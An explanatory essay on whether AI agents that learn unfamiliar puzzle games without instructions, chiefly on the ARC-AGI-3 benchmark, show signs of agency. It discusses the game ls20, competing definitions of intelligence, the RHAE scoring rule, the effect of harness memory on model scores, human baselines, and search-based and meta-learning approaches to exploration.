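# Do agents that learn unfamiliar games without instructions show the beginnings of agency?

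## What learning a game without instructions means

Learning a game without instructions means working out, from play alone, what the controls do, how the game behaves and what counts as winning. People do this whenever they start a new game without reading the manual. AI researchers use it as a test because a program can't pass by recalling rules it read beforehand. The most relevant test here is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The strongest AI models that month scored below 1%. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful human tester on 96% of levels, at least when it ran in software that preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize reports this result in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

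An agent that learns how an unfamiliar game works, discovers what is worth aiming for in it and then pursues that aim looks a lot like something with purposes. Whether it has any is harder to determine, and it helps to start with what a player of these games faces.

### The first level of ls20

One of the public games is labelled ls20. ARC Prize keeps the longer names of its games private so that they don't give away the aim. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) lists what the opening frame contains: a floor of square tiles, a small blue and orange square, a white and grey plus sign, and a black box with a little blue shape inside it. The screen also has a larger blue shape, a yellow bar and three red squares, and nothing on it is marked as the player.

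The newcomer has four buttons. Pressing one moves the blue and orange square by a tile, and the yellow bar shrinks slightly. That single press settles a good deal: the square is the piece under the player's control, and moves are rationed. (If the bar runs out the level restarts. The red squares are lives.)

The black box is straight above the square, and its only open side is five steps away, so the obvious thing to try is walking there. Doing so does not end the level. A second look shows that the larger blue shape is a double-sized copy of the one in the box, but needs a quarter turn to match. The only thing on the floor left to try is the plus sign, six steps from the start. Stepping onto it changes the larger shape. Once the two shapes match, walking into the box ends the level, and a new one appears without explanation.

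Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, describe this level as using a "transformer" to adjust a key so that it activates an exit door. That description comes from people who already understand the game, whereas a newcomer sees coloured cells and has to develop some equivalent of "key" and "door". The second level adds tokens that refill the bar, the third makes the key's colour matter as well as its shape, and the last hides part of the board. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 13 members of the public who tried ls20 with no preparation, six of whom finished all seven levels.

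Engineers call the player an *agent*, meaning any system that receives observations and chooses actions. This definition is deliberately broad enough to include a thermostat, so calling a program an agent leaves open whether it has *agency*, the richer and disputed property of acting for goals that are in some sense one's own. The *environment* is whatever the agent observes and acts on, here the game. A *policy* is the rule, explicit or learned, that turns an agent's history of observations into actions. "Press a random button" is a policy, and the ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in its technical report *ARC-AGI-3*, calculates that this policy wins the first level of ls20 one time in 355.

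*Reward* is a number that signals how well the agent is doing, in training or in play. ls20 supplies almost none. The *win condition* is the game state that the designer has defined as success, and *goal inference* is working out an unstated win condition from what happens on the screen. *Prior knowledge* is everything an agent brings to the game, whether from evolution, design or training. A language model also plays through a *harness*, the program that passes it each observation, stores its notes and carries out its chosen actions.

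### How much a designer can withhold

A game's rules, aim and running score are separate pieces of information, so a designer can hide one and reveal the others. Researchers have used "without instructions" to describe setups that hide very different amounts of this information.

The General Game Playing competition, which began in 2005, gave each program the complete rules of an unfamiliar game in a formal logical language, including the legal moves and the winning positions. The difficulty was working out how to play well from those rules when no programmer had prepared a strategy for that game.

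Agents that learned Atari games in the following decade were given no rules, only the picture on the screen and the score. Rudakov and colleagues recount that MuZero became superhuman on these games without knowledge of their rules. But the score is a big hint about the goal. An agent whose score rises when it eats a dot doesn't have to work out the aim of the game, because the score already ranks the outcomes.

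DeepMind's XLand, a family of simulated three-dimensional worlds from 2021, included the goal in the agent's observations in coded form. The goal might be to get near a certain object in a world whose layout the agent had never seen. The agent only had to discover how to achieve the goal it was given.

ARC-AGI-3 does not show agents the rules, the score or the win condition. The only feedback is the completion of a level, and each game in the 2025 preview had at most ten levels. An agent trained on Atari games could get more feedback in a minute than the preview game ls20 provides from start to finish.

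A game can also have no win condition. The agent then has no goal to infer, so its direction has to come from somewhere else. One possible source is *intrinsic motivation*, a drive such as curiosity that rewards exploring or learning without an external score. Researchers have built agents that earn reward from their own prediction errors, and these agents explored *Super Mario Bros.* with no reward from the game.

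Removing the win condition differs in kind from the other removals because it leaves no aim for the player to discover. The game ls20 has a definite aim, and a player can be right or wrong about what it is. The player can work out that aim without wanting to achieve it, just as a detective can establish what somebody else wanted without wanting it too.

### What ARC-AGI-3 still supplies

The promise of "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals" in ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is too strong if taken literally. The prompt printed in the foundation's technical report begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The rest explains how to submit an action and that the model's whole reply will carry over to its next turn. The prompt therefore tells the model that it is in a game, that it can win, and that winning is its goal, omitting only the win condition.

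*ARC-AGI-3* names four components of what it calls agentic intelligence: exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. In goal-setting, the agent must decide what to target from its "own intrinsic drive and environmental cues". It is hard to see what role an intrinsic drive plays when the second sentence of the prompt is an order to win. The ARC Prize Foundation's later account of GPT-6 Astra's results drops the phrase and describes goal-setting as identifying target states with only sparse rewards, which fits the prompt much better. The human testers also had external incentives. By ARC Prize's account, they got the same prompt as the models and were paid about $130 for the session, plus $5 for every game they solved.

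The agent also receives a list of the currently available actions with every frame, according to ARC Prize's documentation. Each game uses some subset of five keys, an undo and a click on a chosen cell. The first four keys correspond to up, down, left and right. In games that use clicks, the agent learns that it may click but not which of the 4,096 cells to choose. The system also reports defeats and the number of levels needed to win.

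The order of the levels also helps the player learn. The designers made the first level of every game easy, to show the core interaction without words, and they accept that random play will sometimes win it. On the other levels, a random policy should not succeed more than once in 10,000 attempts. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine what the earlier ones introduced. By the time the key's colour begins to matter in ls20, the player has had two lessons designed with the later levels in mind.

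Finally, the designers assumed only that players have what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, the basic expectations that humans seem to have very early in life. These are that objects hold together and persist, that shapes have symmetries, insides and outsides, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects act with intent and pursue goals. The designers banned numbers, letters, recognisable pictures of keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". Because they included the expectation about intent, the games require players who can already recognise goal-directed behaviour on screen.

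The games still rely on a little cultural knowledge, despite the ban on it. A shrinking bar for moves and a row of tokens for lives are video game conventions that no infant knows. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo*, ran into this when he tried to write a solver for ls20 by hand. The preview version counted moves with a row of purple dots, and his short function for reading them assumed that the dots stood for moves, would stay in the same place in the display and would disappear over time. About 80% of his code went into such visual processing and rather little into reasoning. When he showed the screen to ChatGPT, its description wrongly applied another cultural convention, treating the three red squares as the buttons that close and minimise a window.

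Independent researchers often give their agents much more guidance. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) uses a description stating that later levels usually extend earlier mechanics and that the same moves from the same start always produce the same results. The prompt in *VISTA* (2026) directs the agent to build a compact, revisable model of the game and to state what it expects to see before each play. Both are sensible engineering, but a system that keeps a model of the game after being told to provides only weak evidence that it would have done so unasked. ARC Prize now reports results under two harnesses: a Standard one that carries forward only the notes a model saves, and a Provider Adapter that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories.

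### What people bring to a new game

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) studied how much of human skill at unfamiliar games is learned during play and how much comes from prior knowledge. They did this by removing the prior knowledge piece by piece.

In the first experiment, forty people played a small platform game without instructions and finished it in just under a minute, with about 3,000 key inputs. Another forty played the same game with its pictures replaced by meaningless textures, and needed about two minutes and 6,500 inputs. A reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and reward, took about four million inputs on either version.

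For the main experiment they built a larger game in which the player must fetch a key and carry it to a door, past spikes and an angry pink creature. They then made versions that differed in appearance or controls, while the underlying structure and the shortest route stayed the same. Each version had its own 120 players, recruited online. The instructions were to finish as fast as possible with the arrow keys, and the researchers disclosed nothing about the goal. Most of the versions attacked what players could read off the screen:

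| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths | Distinct game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders that need an odd sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects drawn as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Objects drawn with the wrong meaning (spikes as ice cream, the key and door as dangers) | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
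| Textured empty space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All the visual cues about objects removed | 20 | 40 | about nine times the original |

Turning the picture on its side, so that things fell sideways, raised the time to nearly three minutes, as did reversing the arrow keys.

The 20-minute figure probably overstates how well the players did, because many of them gave up. The researchers had to raise the payment from $1 to $2.25 to keep people playing. Many participants, whose movements had become almost random, said the only way to finish the level was to memorise it.

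People can infer a game's unstated aims from what its objects look like. In the original game, nearly everybody went to the key before the door, but only 42 of 120 did so when the objects were drawn as plain blocks. Dubey and colleagues also showed that such inferences can mislead, using a tiny game with a robot, a princess and some hidden rewards. Thirty people assumed the aim was to reach the princess and walked straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

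To check whether the altered versions were simply harder to look at, the researchers ran a curiosity-driven learning agent on similar versions of the small game. Plain blocks, decoys and textured space made no significant difference to its performance. It needed nearly twice as many moves when nothing looked alike, which the researchers attributed to its type of neural network having a built-in bias towards treating similar patches of an image similarly. The check is decent, but it used a simpler game than the human players had, because the full one was too hard for the learning agents of the time. It also averaged only the runs that succeeded.

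Judging by these numbers, the ban on keys and flowers in ARC-AGI-3 seems milder than it sounds. It removes roughly what the plain-block version removed, which made people take a little over twice as long. ARC-AGI-3 keeps visible objects and the rule that things that look alike behave alike, the two cues whose removal hurt performance most. If the results from one platform game generalize, people who encounter ls20 for the first time can still use the most valuable part of their prior knowledge.

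The newer human data come from ARC Prize, which has published 342 replays of people playing its 25 public games. Success rates run from ten out of ten on one game to two out of fourteen on another. The games vary far more than Dubey's, but nobody masked one cue at a time, so we can't tell from the replays which expectations helped the players. Banwait's program gives a partial sense of how much can be learned from a first look. It measures the geometry of a game's opening frame, then uses hand-written rules to guess roles such as player, goal and move counter. On 23 games that he had not used while building it, the geometry was always right, but the guesses about roles were right between 6% and 50% of the time. People may well guess better, but much of what a game piece is for can't be seen in a still picture, so a player has to press a button to find out.

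### From play to agency

The case for seeing the beginnings of agency in an agent that does all this can be put in five steps.

1. To win in few moves, an agent has to know what its moves will do before it makes them. An efficient player therefore has a *world model*: information in the agent from which the effects of actions can be predicted.
2. Nobody states the win condition, so the agent must find an aim and arrange its play around it. It therefore has a *goal*: an outcome that its behaviour is organised to bring about, whoever set it.
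3. Where several aims are open, the agent takes up some and leaves others. If it does so consistently it has *preferences*: a stable ranking of outcomes that guides choice across situations.
4. The agent acts through a piece on the board, and must know which piece that is and what it can do. It therefore has a *self-model*: a representation of itself, which may run from the object it controls up to what it knows and tends to do.
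5. A system in which a world model, goals, preferences and a self-model work together has the rudiments of agency.

ls20 makes this sound almost trivial. A player who walks to the plus sign, watches the blue shape turn and heads back to the box seems to have all four. The ARC Prize Foundation commits itself only to something like the first two steps, and it does not claim on the strength of Astra's results that the model has general intelligence.

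Learning ls20 doesn't obviously support any step of this argument. The inference to a world model depends on the agent winning efficiently, because winning alone requires very little. Rudakov and colleagues solved a median of 30 of the 52 preview levels with a program that does no learning and only keeps a map of the moves it has tried, given up to tens of thousands of moves per game. The definition of a goal counts any outcome "whoever set it", but agency requires goals of one's own, and in ARC-AGI-3 the instruction to win comes from the prompt. A game with a single win condition offers little evidence of preferences, because the only choice left is between routes to it. An agent can learn that it is the blue and orange square by pressing one button, but this is much less than knowing what it knows.

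The conclusion also doesn't specify whether "a system" means the model alone or the model together with its harness. If the harness stores the notes that the player uses from one level to the next, the two together may have something that the model alone lacks.

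## Game learning as a measure of general intelligence

The people who build tests like ARC-AGI-3 are mostly interested in intelligence, and only incidentally in agency. They reason that a system that can master games nobody prepared it for must have some general ability, whereas a chess program is skilled only at chess. How far that reasoning holds depends on what "intelligence" means, and there are two competing exact definitions.

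### Two definitions of intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent with policy π plays an environment μ in turns, sending an action and receiving an observation and a reward. V(π, μ) is the total reward it can expect to collect there, on a scale where the total never exceeds 1. The agent's intelligence is then

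Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Simple environments therefore count the most. If one environment needs a program ten bits longer than another's, it counts about a thousandth as much.

The ideal agent under this definition is AIXI, which Hutter had described in 2000. Before each move, AIXI considers every program that would have produced all its observations and rewards so far, given its past actions, and gives more weight to shorter programs. It finds the course of action with the highest weighted average reward across these programs, makes the first move and then repeats the process. In ls20, once a key press moved the blue and orange square, AIXI would eliminate every program in which that press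 leaves the square in place. No agent can beat AIXI on this measure, because AIXI plans with essentially the same weights that are used to calculate its score.

Nobody can build AIXI, since no algorithm computes K and there are infinitely many programs to consider. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Joel Veness (2011) came closer to a practical test by running simple learning agents in randomly generated short programs. A deeper problem is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Jan Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that AIXI can behave terribly if the language is chosen perversely, and they concluded that the measure is entirely subjective.

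François Chollet, who later co-founded ARC Prize, proposed the other definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). His complaint about most AI tests was that developers can buy skill. With enough training data or enough hand-written rules they can reach a high score at almost any fixed task, and the score then reflects their effort more than the system's intelligence. He defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency over a stated scope of tasks. Schematically, each task contributes

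skill reached × generalization difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

and the full formula averages this over the tasks in the scope and over the different courses that training might take. Chollet expresses difficulty, prior knowledge and experience in terms of information. Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that the best answer to the training situations doesn't already contain. Prior knowledge counts only so far as it helps with the task.

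Suppose a programmer writes the winning moves for ls20 into a program. Under Legg and Hutter's formula, the program gets full marks in that environment but very few elsewhere, so the moves add almost nothing to its overall score. Chollet's formula gives it almost nothing even on ls20, because the programmer supplied the solution and the program didn't generalize to anything new.

The definitions differ more for a model trained on an enormous range of games and puzzles. Legg and Hutter count its performance regardless of how the model achieved it. Chollet divides performance by the training relevant to the task, so two models that play identically can differ greatly in intelligence if one needed far more such training.

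They also disagree about which tasks matter. Most computable environments look nothing like a game a person would recognise, and in many of them expecting objects to persist would be useless. Chollet thinks generality only makes sense relative to a range of tasks, and he chose the tasks that humans can learn. ARC-AGI-3 follows him and allows humans and machines to rely on the same basic expectations.

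### How ARC-AGI-3 computes its score

The official score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), compares an agent's moves with those of people playing the same game for the first time. For each level, ARC Prize divides the human baseline by the agent's move count and squares the result. Thinking and tool calls that don't change the game don't count as moves. A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, and the overall score is the unweighted average across games.

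In a five-level game with a baseline of 10 moves per level, an agent might complete the first four levels in 10, 10, 20 and 40 moves and fail the last.

| Level | Agent's moves | Level score | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.0625 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | not completed | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 4 out of a possible 15, or 26.7%. Playing the first four levels perfectly would have raised that only to 66.7%, because a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In ls20, a real game with seven levels, the last level carries a quarter of the weight.

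ARC Prize changed two parts of the scoring rule soon after launch. Its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records on 14 April that the baseline moved from the second-best human on each level to the median human, and that the maximum level score rose from 1 to 1.15. With an even number of players, the baseline is the slower of the middle two, so third place out of four. ARC Prize said it changed the baseline because, on at least one level, an unlucky early choice could put the minimum number of moves out of reach. It said it raised the maximum because a player could beat the baseline comfortably on every level but one and still finish below 100%. Together the changes added about half a percentage point to scores.

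The size of the new cap is a little unclear. The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* squares it, which would allow a level score of 1.32, while the accompanying text and the current documentation both give a maximum of 1.15. Either way, high scores on some levels can now make up for low scores on others. An agent that scores 1.15 on the first four levels of the example can take 11 moves on the fifth and still get 100% for the game. ARC Prize says a perfect score means the AI matched the median human on every level, which was true under the old cap but isn't strictly true now.

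RHAE takes its idea of efficiency from Chollet's definition, but it measures only the experience an agent uses inside the game, not its prior knowledge or training. ARC Prize tries to compensate by keeping 110 of the 135 games private and designing them to be unlike the 25 public ones. The main question about the scores is now whether those precautions are enough.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

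When the benchmark launched in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 0.40%. Four months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and within about two weeks Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. ARC Prize later measured GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, the harness that preserves hidden reasoning.

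ARC Prize published its results for the year on 4 December. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports Standard scores of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 49.8% for Gemini 4 Argon. ARC Prize's *Results* also lists the higher scores for these models but doesn't name the harness. For Fable 5.2, it can only plausibly be the adapter.

| Model | Month (2026) | Plain official harness | Provider Adapter |
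|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Both columns show fast progress, but the increase from 7.8% to 99.9% reflects both a new model and a new harness. The ranking also depends on the harness. Fable 5.2 is well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra in the plain harness and slightly behind it in the adapter.

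### Why the harness matters so much

OpenAI had already worked out most of the explanation in July, when it wondered why a model that could solve open problems in mathematics did so badly at puzzle games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the trouble to memory, because the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

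The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history could hold only about 42 frames. Later in a long game, the model no longer had a record of the easy opening levels that were meant to teach it the controls.

OpenAI turned on two settings from its own products. *Retained reasoning* keeps the model's private thinking from one move to the next, and *compaction* summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI was testing its own model with its own settings, on the easier public set that ARC Prize excludes from official results, and it reported only the settings' combined effect. But ARC Prize's later adapter runs on private games support the general finding.

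Raising Astra's reasoning effort from medium to maximum lifted its score from 38.6% to 62.7% in the Standard harness, but only from 98.4% to 98.6% in the adapter. This difference is consistent with the model using much of its effort in the Standard harness to reconstruct what it had already worked out a move earlier.

Astra needed both the memory in its harness and whatever makes it a better model to get its score. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same kind of memory in OpenAI's test and got 38.3% on easier games. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is therefore wrong to suggest in its headline that the harness alone produced the result.

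ARC Prize had good reasons to be suspicious of harnesses, and the best comes from a team at Duke University. The team let a model run Python code to search and transform its own history, and tuned this harness on three public games. The model solved all three in about as many moves as people take. ARC Prize then tried the harness on games the team hadn't seen. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of tr87, but on bp35 the model scored 0% with or without it.

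The tr87 result shows that the model could read the frames and operate the controls, so poor perception didn't cause its original score of zero. The bp35 result shows that success in one game guarantees little about the next. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes from this contrast that specially engineered harnesses are no use for measuring progress towards general intelligence. Two games are weak evidence for such a broad claim, and searchable history remains a useful idea. Faisal says that Alexis Fox, the Duke work's lead author, and her co-authors won first place in ARC Prize's 2026 paper competition for giving a model its complete history and letting it search that record with code.

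These cases differ in the kind of help the player receives. A harness that contains strategies for the games gives the player some of its designer's intelligence, and under Chollet's formula those strategies would count as prior knowledge and lower the player's score. An adapter that retains the player's reasoning between moves adds no information about any game. The human testers also remembered their thoughts from one move to the next, so the adapter seems the fairer condition for a comparison with people.

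The case is less clear for comparisons between companies. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize responded to OpenAI in July by defending a standard setup without provider-specific settings. ARC Prize has since decided to publish both results side by side.

### Objections to the score

Critics first objected to the human baseline. In the Hacker News thread *ARC-AGI-3*, a commenter relayed complaints that the original "human" was the second-best performer in a group of people who had signed up to solve puzzles. Chollet replied there that ARC Prize had hired ordinary members of the public, many of them unemployed or under-employed, whereas other benchmarks use people with doctorates. His reply answers the complaint about hiring experts but does not justify using the second-best performer. ARC Prize largely conceded that point in April by switching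 to the median.

The median still leaves out everyone who failed, because ARC Prize ranks only the people who completed a given level. Two of 14 testers finished the last level of bp35, so the baseline there is the slower of those two. OpenAI estimates from the published gameplay logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% and the human "100%" shown beside it in July was much wider than the gap between the model and a typical person. With its memory switched on, the model scored about ten points below the average tester on the public games.

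momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, goes further and calls the contrast between human and AI scores "basically p-hacking", since ARC Prize admitted only games that at least two people had solved and then defined human performance as 100%. There is something to this. ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games on people and kept 135, and choosing games that humans can do, with no matching requirement for machines, will tend to favour humans. The foundation's answer is that it set out to find things people can do and AI can't. That is a legitimate aim, though it makes the launch figures a measure of the gap on tasks selected partly for human success. The later scores matter more here: if the selection had made the games unfair to machines in some lasting way, no model would have reached 100% by November.

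Some people have complained about the squared penalty because the resulting score doesn't show how many levels a model completed. ARC Prize defends the penalty as a way to discount blind trial and error, and points to a similar measure in robot navigation that weights success by path length. Without squaring, a player that needs twice as many moves as a human would score 50%, which the foundation considers too generous.

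However, the penalty can give similar scores to very different performances. ARC Prize stops a run when the agent has used five times the baseline on a level. An agent that finishes all seven levels of a game at that limit scores 4%. An agent that plays the first level as well as a person and then gets stuck scores 3.6%, even though it has understood almost none of the game and the slower agent has understood all of it. Reports of low RHAE scores should therefore include the number of levels completed.

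momom2 objected that the cap prevents the score from reflecting superhuman play. ARC Prize had set the cap because it worried that one lucky exploit, such as finishing a 20-move level in two moves, would outweigh all the other results. The objection mattered little in practice while models scored below 1%. Now that several score above 97%, RHAE can't distinguish an agent that slightly beats the median person from one that needs half as many moves.

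The bare prompt is harder to judge. OpenAI points out that a benchmark also measures its prompting, and that the models are not told how they will be scored, so they have no instruction to save moves. But the human testers had the same prompt and earned nothing extra for solving games quickly. The format was less equal, because people saw a coloured picture while the models, according to OpenAI, received each frame as text.

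Chollet's own definition makes the objection about training the most pressing. Private games prevent a developer from memorising solutions, but not from training a model on thousands of similar games. ARC Prize suspects something like this happened with its earlier benchmarks of static puzzles. When given a puzzle as bare numbers, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the colours that ARC tasks assign to those numbers, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark.

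The evidence for ARC-AGI-3 is more indirect. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on games of the same genre, but notes that the test can't identify what data Anthropic used. ARC Prize credited Opus 5's ARC-AGI-3 score to stronger logical reasoning, and both explanations could be true.

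Systems built for the benchmark give some idea of what targeting can achieve. Tufa Labs won the 2025 preview competition with 12.58% and the 2026 competition with 72.56%. This is impressive, but a specialist system's 72.56% is not the same evidence of general intelligence as a general-purpose model's 70.3%, and RHAE alone doesn't capture the difference.

### Games drawn from a wider range

To address the problem of familiarity, Lance Ying and colleagues (2025) propose suites of games with novel underlying structures in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*. New games would be added continually so that agents can't train on all of them in advance. They want to measure how quickly an agent forms and revises its model of an unfamiliar game. A final score is too coarse for this, because an agent can win with a poor model through a lot of trial and error, or understand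 a game well but play it badly. The paper only proposes a kind of benchmark, so it has no scores to compare with ARC-AGI-3's.

In 2026, Ying and another group built something closer to a working test with *AI GameStore*. It is meant to sample from all the games that people might design for other people to play. For the first sample, language models with human help produced 100 simplified games based on the top charts of Apple's App Store and Steam. Seven leading models that could process images played short episodes, and the best of them scored less than 10% of the human average on most of the games. The models had particular trouble with games that required memory, planning or learning how the game's world worked.

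*AI GameStore* samples games that people enjoy and compares models with the average player, while ARC-AGI-3 removes as much cultural content as possible and compares models with the median person who succeeds. The broader sample in *AI GameStore* lets in prior knowledge, since a game adapted from a popular title will resemble things that both people and models have met before. By Chollet's standard, that makes it a worse test of learning, though it is probably a better test of whether a system can cope with the range of things humans do for fun. Its published scores also predate the models that now reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, so they are weak evidence about current models.

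All of these tests sample a tiny part of what either definition covers. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* argues that its games isolate demands common to real tasks, such as novelty and ambiguity. Even so, ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote of Astra's result that "we lack evidence to call this AGI [artificial general intelligence] yet". ARC Prize's next benchmark, due in early 2027, is meant to test whether systems can invent new ideas. A near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that a system can learn small, turn-based, solvable games very efficiently. It is weaker evidence about messier tasks, and it gets weaker the more the developer trained for such games.

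### A high score leaves open whose goals they are

Even a perfect measure of intelligence, in either sense, would not measure agency. Legg and Hutter's formula takes the reward as given by the environment. The choices of AIXI, the most intelligent agent their definition allows, depend entirely on that reward, so if its sign were reversed, AIXI would pursue the opposite outcome with equal skill. Chollet's formula likewise takes the tasks as given, and RHAE uses only two numbers for each level, the agent's move count and the human baseline. If ARC Prize redefined winning ls20 as losing all three lives as fast as possible, a strong player could score just as well.

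A score of zero also doesn't imply that an agent has no goals of its own. Three of the ten human testers of the public game ka59 scored zero because they didn't complete a single level.

ARC Prize also excluded as low effort the sessions of a small group of testers who clicked rapidly through the games, often abandoning the hard ones to attempt more of the easy ones. *ARC-AGI-3* attributes this to a misinterpretation of the incentives, but skipping hard games was an understandable plan when testers earned a bonus for each game they solved and had only 90 minutes. These may have been the testers whose play showed their own aims most clearly.

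## How agents learn an unknown game

In the 2025 competition for the preview version of ARC-AGI-3, two entries got almost the same score. A program that mapped each game screen by screen completed 12 levels in 278,158 moves and scored 3.64%. A language model completed one level in 79 moves, crashed often, and scored 3.70% (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-3 Preview*, 2025).

Anyone asking whether an agent understands a game will want to tell these two apart, but can't do so from the score. Most systems for unfamiliar games use one or more of five methods, which differ mainly in what the agent keeps from each move.

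### Searching screen by screen

The simplest method treats every distinct screen as a place on a map. The program reduces each screen to a short code, called a hash, to quickly recognise screens it has seen before. Under each hash, it records the actions it has tried there and the screens they led to. If the current screen has an untried action, the program tries it. If not, it follows the map to the nearest screen that has one. The explorer by Rudakov and colleagues works this way.

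In a small game invented for illustration, five tiles lie in a row, with a blue square on the middle one. The leftmost tile is white and the rightmost is grey. Two unlabelled buttons move the square left and right. Moving the square onto the white tile turns the grey tile green, and moving it onto the green tile ends the level. A player who knew all this would need six moves.

Suppose the program always tries the right button first. It walks to the grey tile, where nothing happens, and bumps into the edge. Then it works its way back to the left. On the tile next to the white one it hasn't yet tried the right button, so it takes a step to the right and has to come back. It reaches the white tile on move 9. The grey tile turns green, which makes every screen from here on new to the program, even though the square is standing where it has stood before. Four presses of the right button end the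 level on move 13. (Trying left first also takes 13 moves.)

The second level has nine tiles, the square again starts in the middle, and the white and grey tiles have swapped ends. None of the old hashes match, so the program starts over. It needs 27 moves when 12 would be enough.

After the first level, the program has a table of twelve correct entries, each giving the result of pressing one button on one screen. It can use them to retrace its steps, but the table doesn't connect the right button on one screen with the right button on another, or describe what ends a level. The program found the green tile because it had few other things left to try.

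Irrelevant detail makes exploration much harder because it multiplies the number of screens. If the game also had three lamps that the player could switch on and off to no purpose, there could be eight times as many screens to explore. If it had a shrinking bar that counted moves, no screen would ever repeat, so the designer would have to make the program ignore the bar.

StochasticGoose from Tufa Labs, which won the preview competition, dealt with part of this problem by learning. Its neural network predicts which actions will change the screen, and the agent favours those. In the game vc33, it made nearly 350 clicks that did nothing before it learned which things were clickable. Unlike the table, this knowledge generalises, because a clickable shape still looks clickable in a new place. But the network predicts only whether the screen will change, not how. StochasticGoose scored 12.58%,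 completing 18 levels in 255,964 moves, or about 14,000 per level.

Blind Squirrel, which came second with 6.71%, built a map of screens and discarded actions that led in circles or had no effect. Each time its score improved, it labelled the level's screens with their distance from the success and trained a small network to rank moves by how promising they looked. It could therefore estimate progress, but only after reaching a first success by chance. ARC Prize concluded that some of its preview games were too easy to beat by brute force.

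### Learning to adapt by playing other games

In another method, agents do most of their learning before the unknown game begins. For DeepMind's XLand project in 2021, researchers trained agents on about 700,000 games in 4,000 simulated worlds, adjusting the mix as the agents improved. The agents then earned at least some reward on every task left out of training that a person could solve, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. Earning some reward is a low bar, however, and the agents' observations included their goal.

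In the worlds of DeepMind's 2023 agent AdA, two objects that touch may turn into something else, and the agent often has to discover which pairs do what. It gets several tries at each task. The world resets between tries but the agent's memory does not, so an early try spent finding out the rules can help in later ones. The network's weights are fixed by this stage, and everything AdA learns about the new task is held in its memory of recent events. On tasks held out of training, it improved over a handful of tries about as quickly as human players did. Training rewarded agents that made good use of their tries, and AdA learned to experiment as one way of doing so, without being programmed to.

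AdA is good evidence that an agent can learn to learn rules, but it provides no evidence about whether an agent can infer its goal, because AdA could also see its goal.

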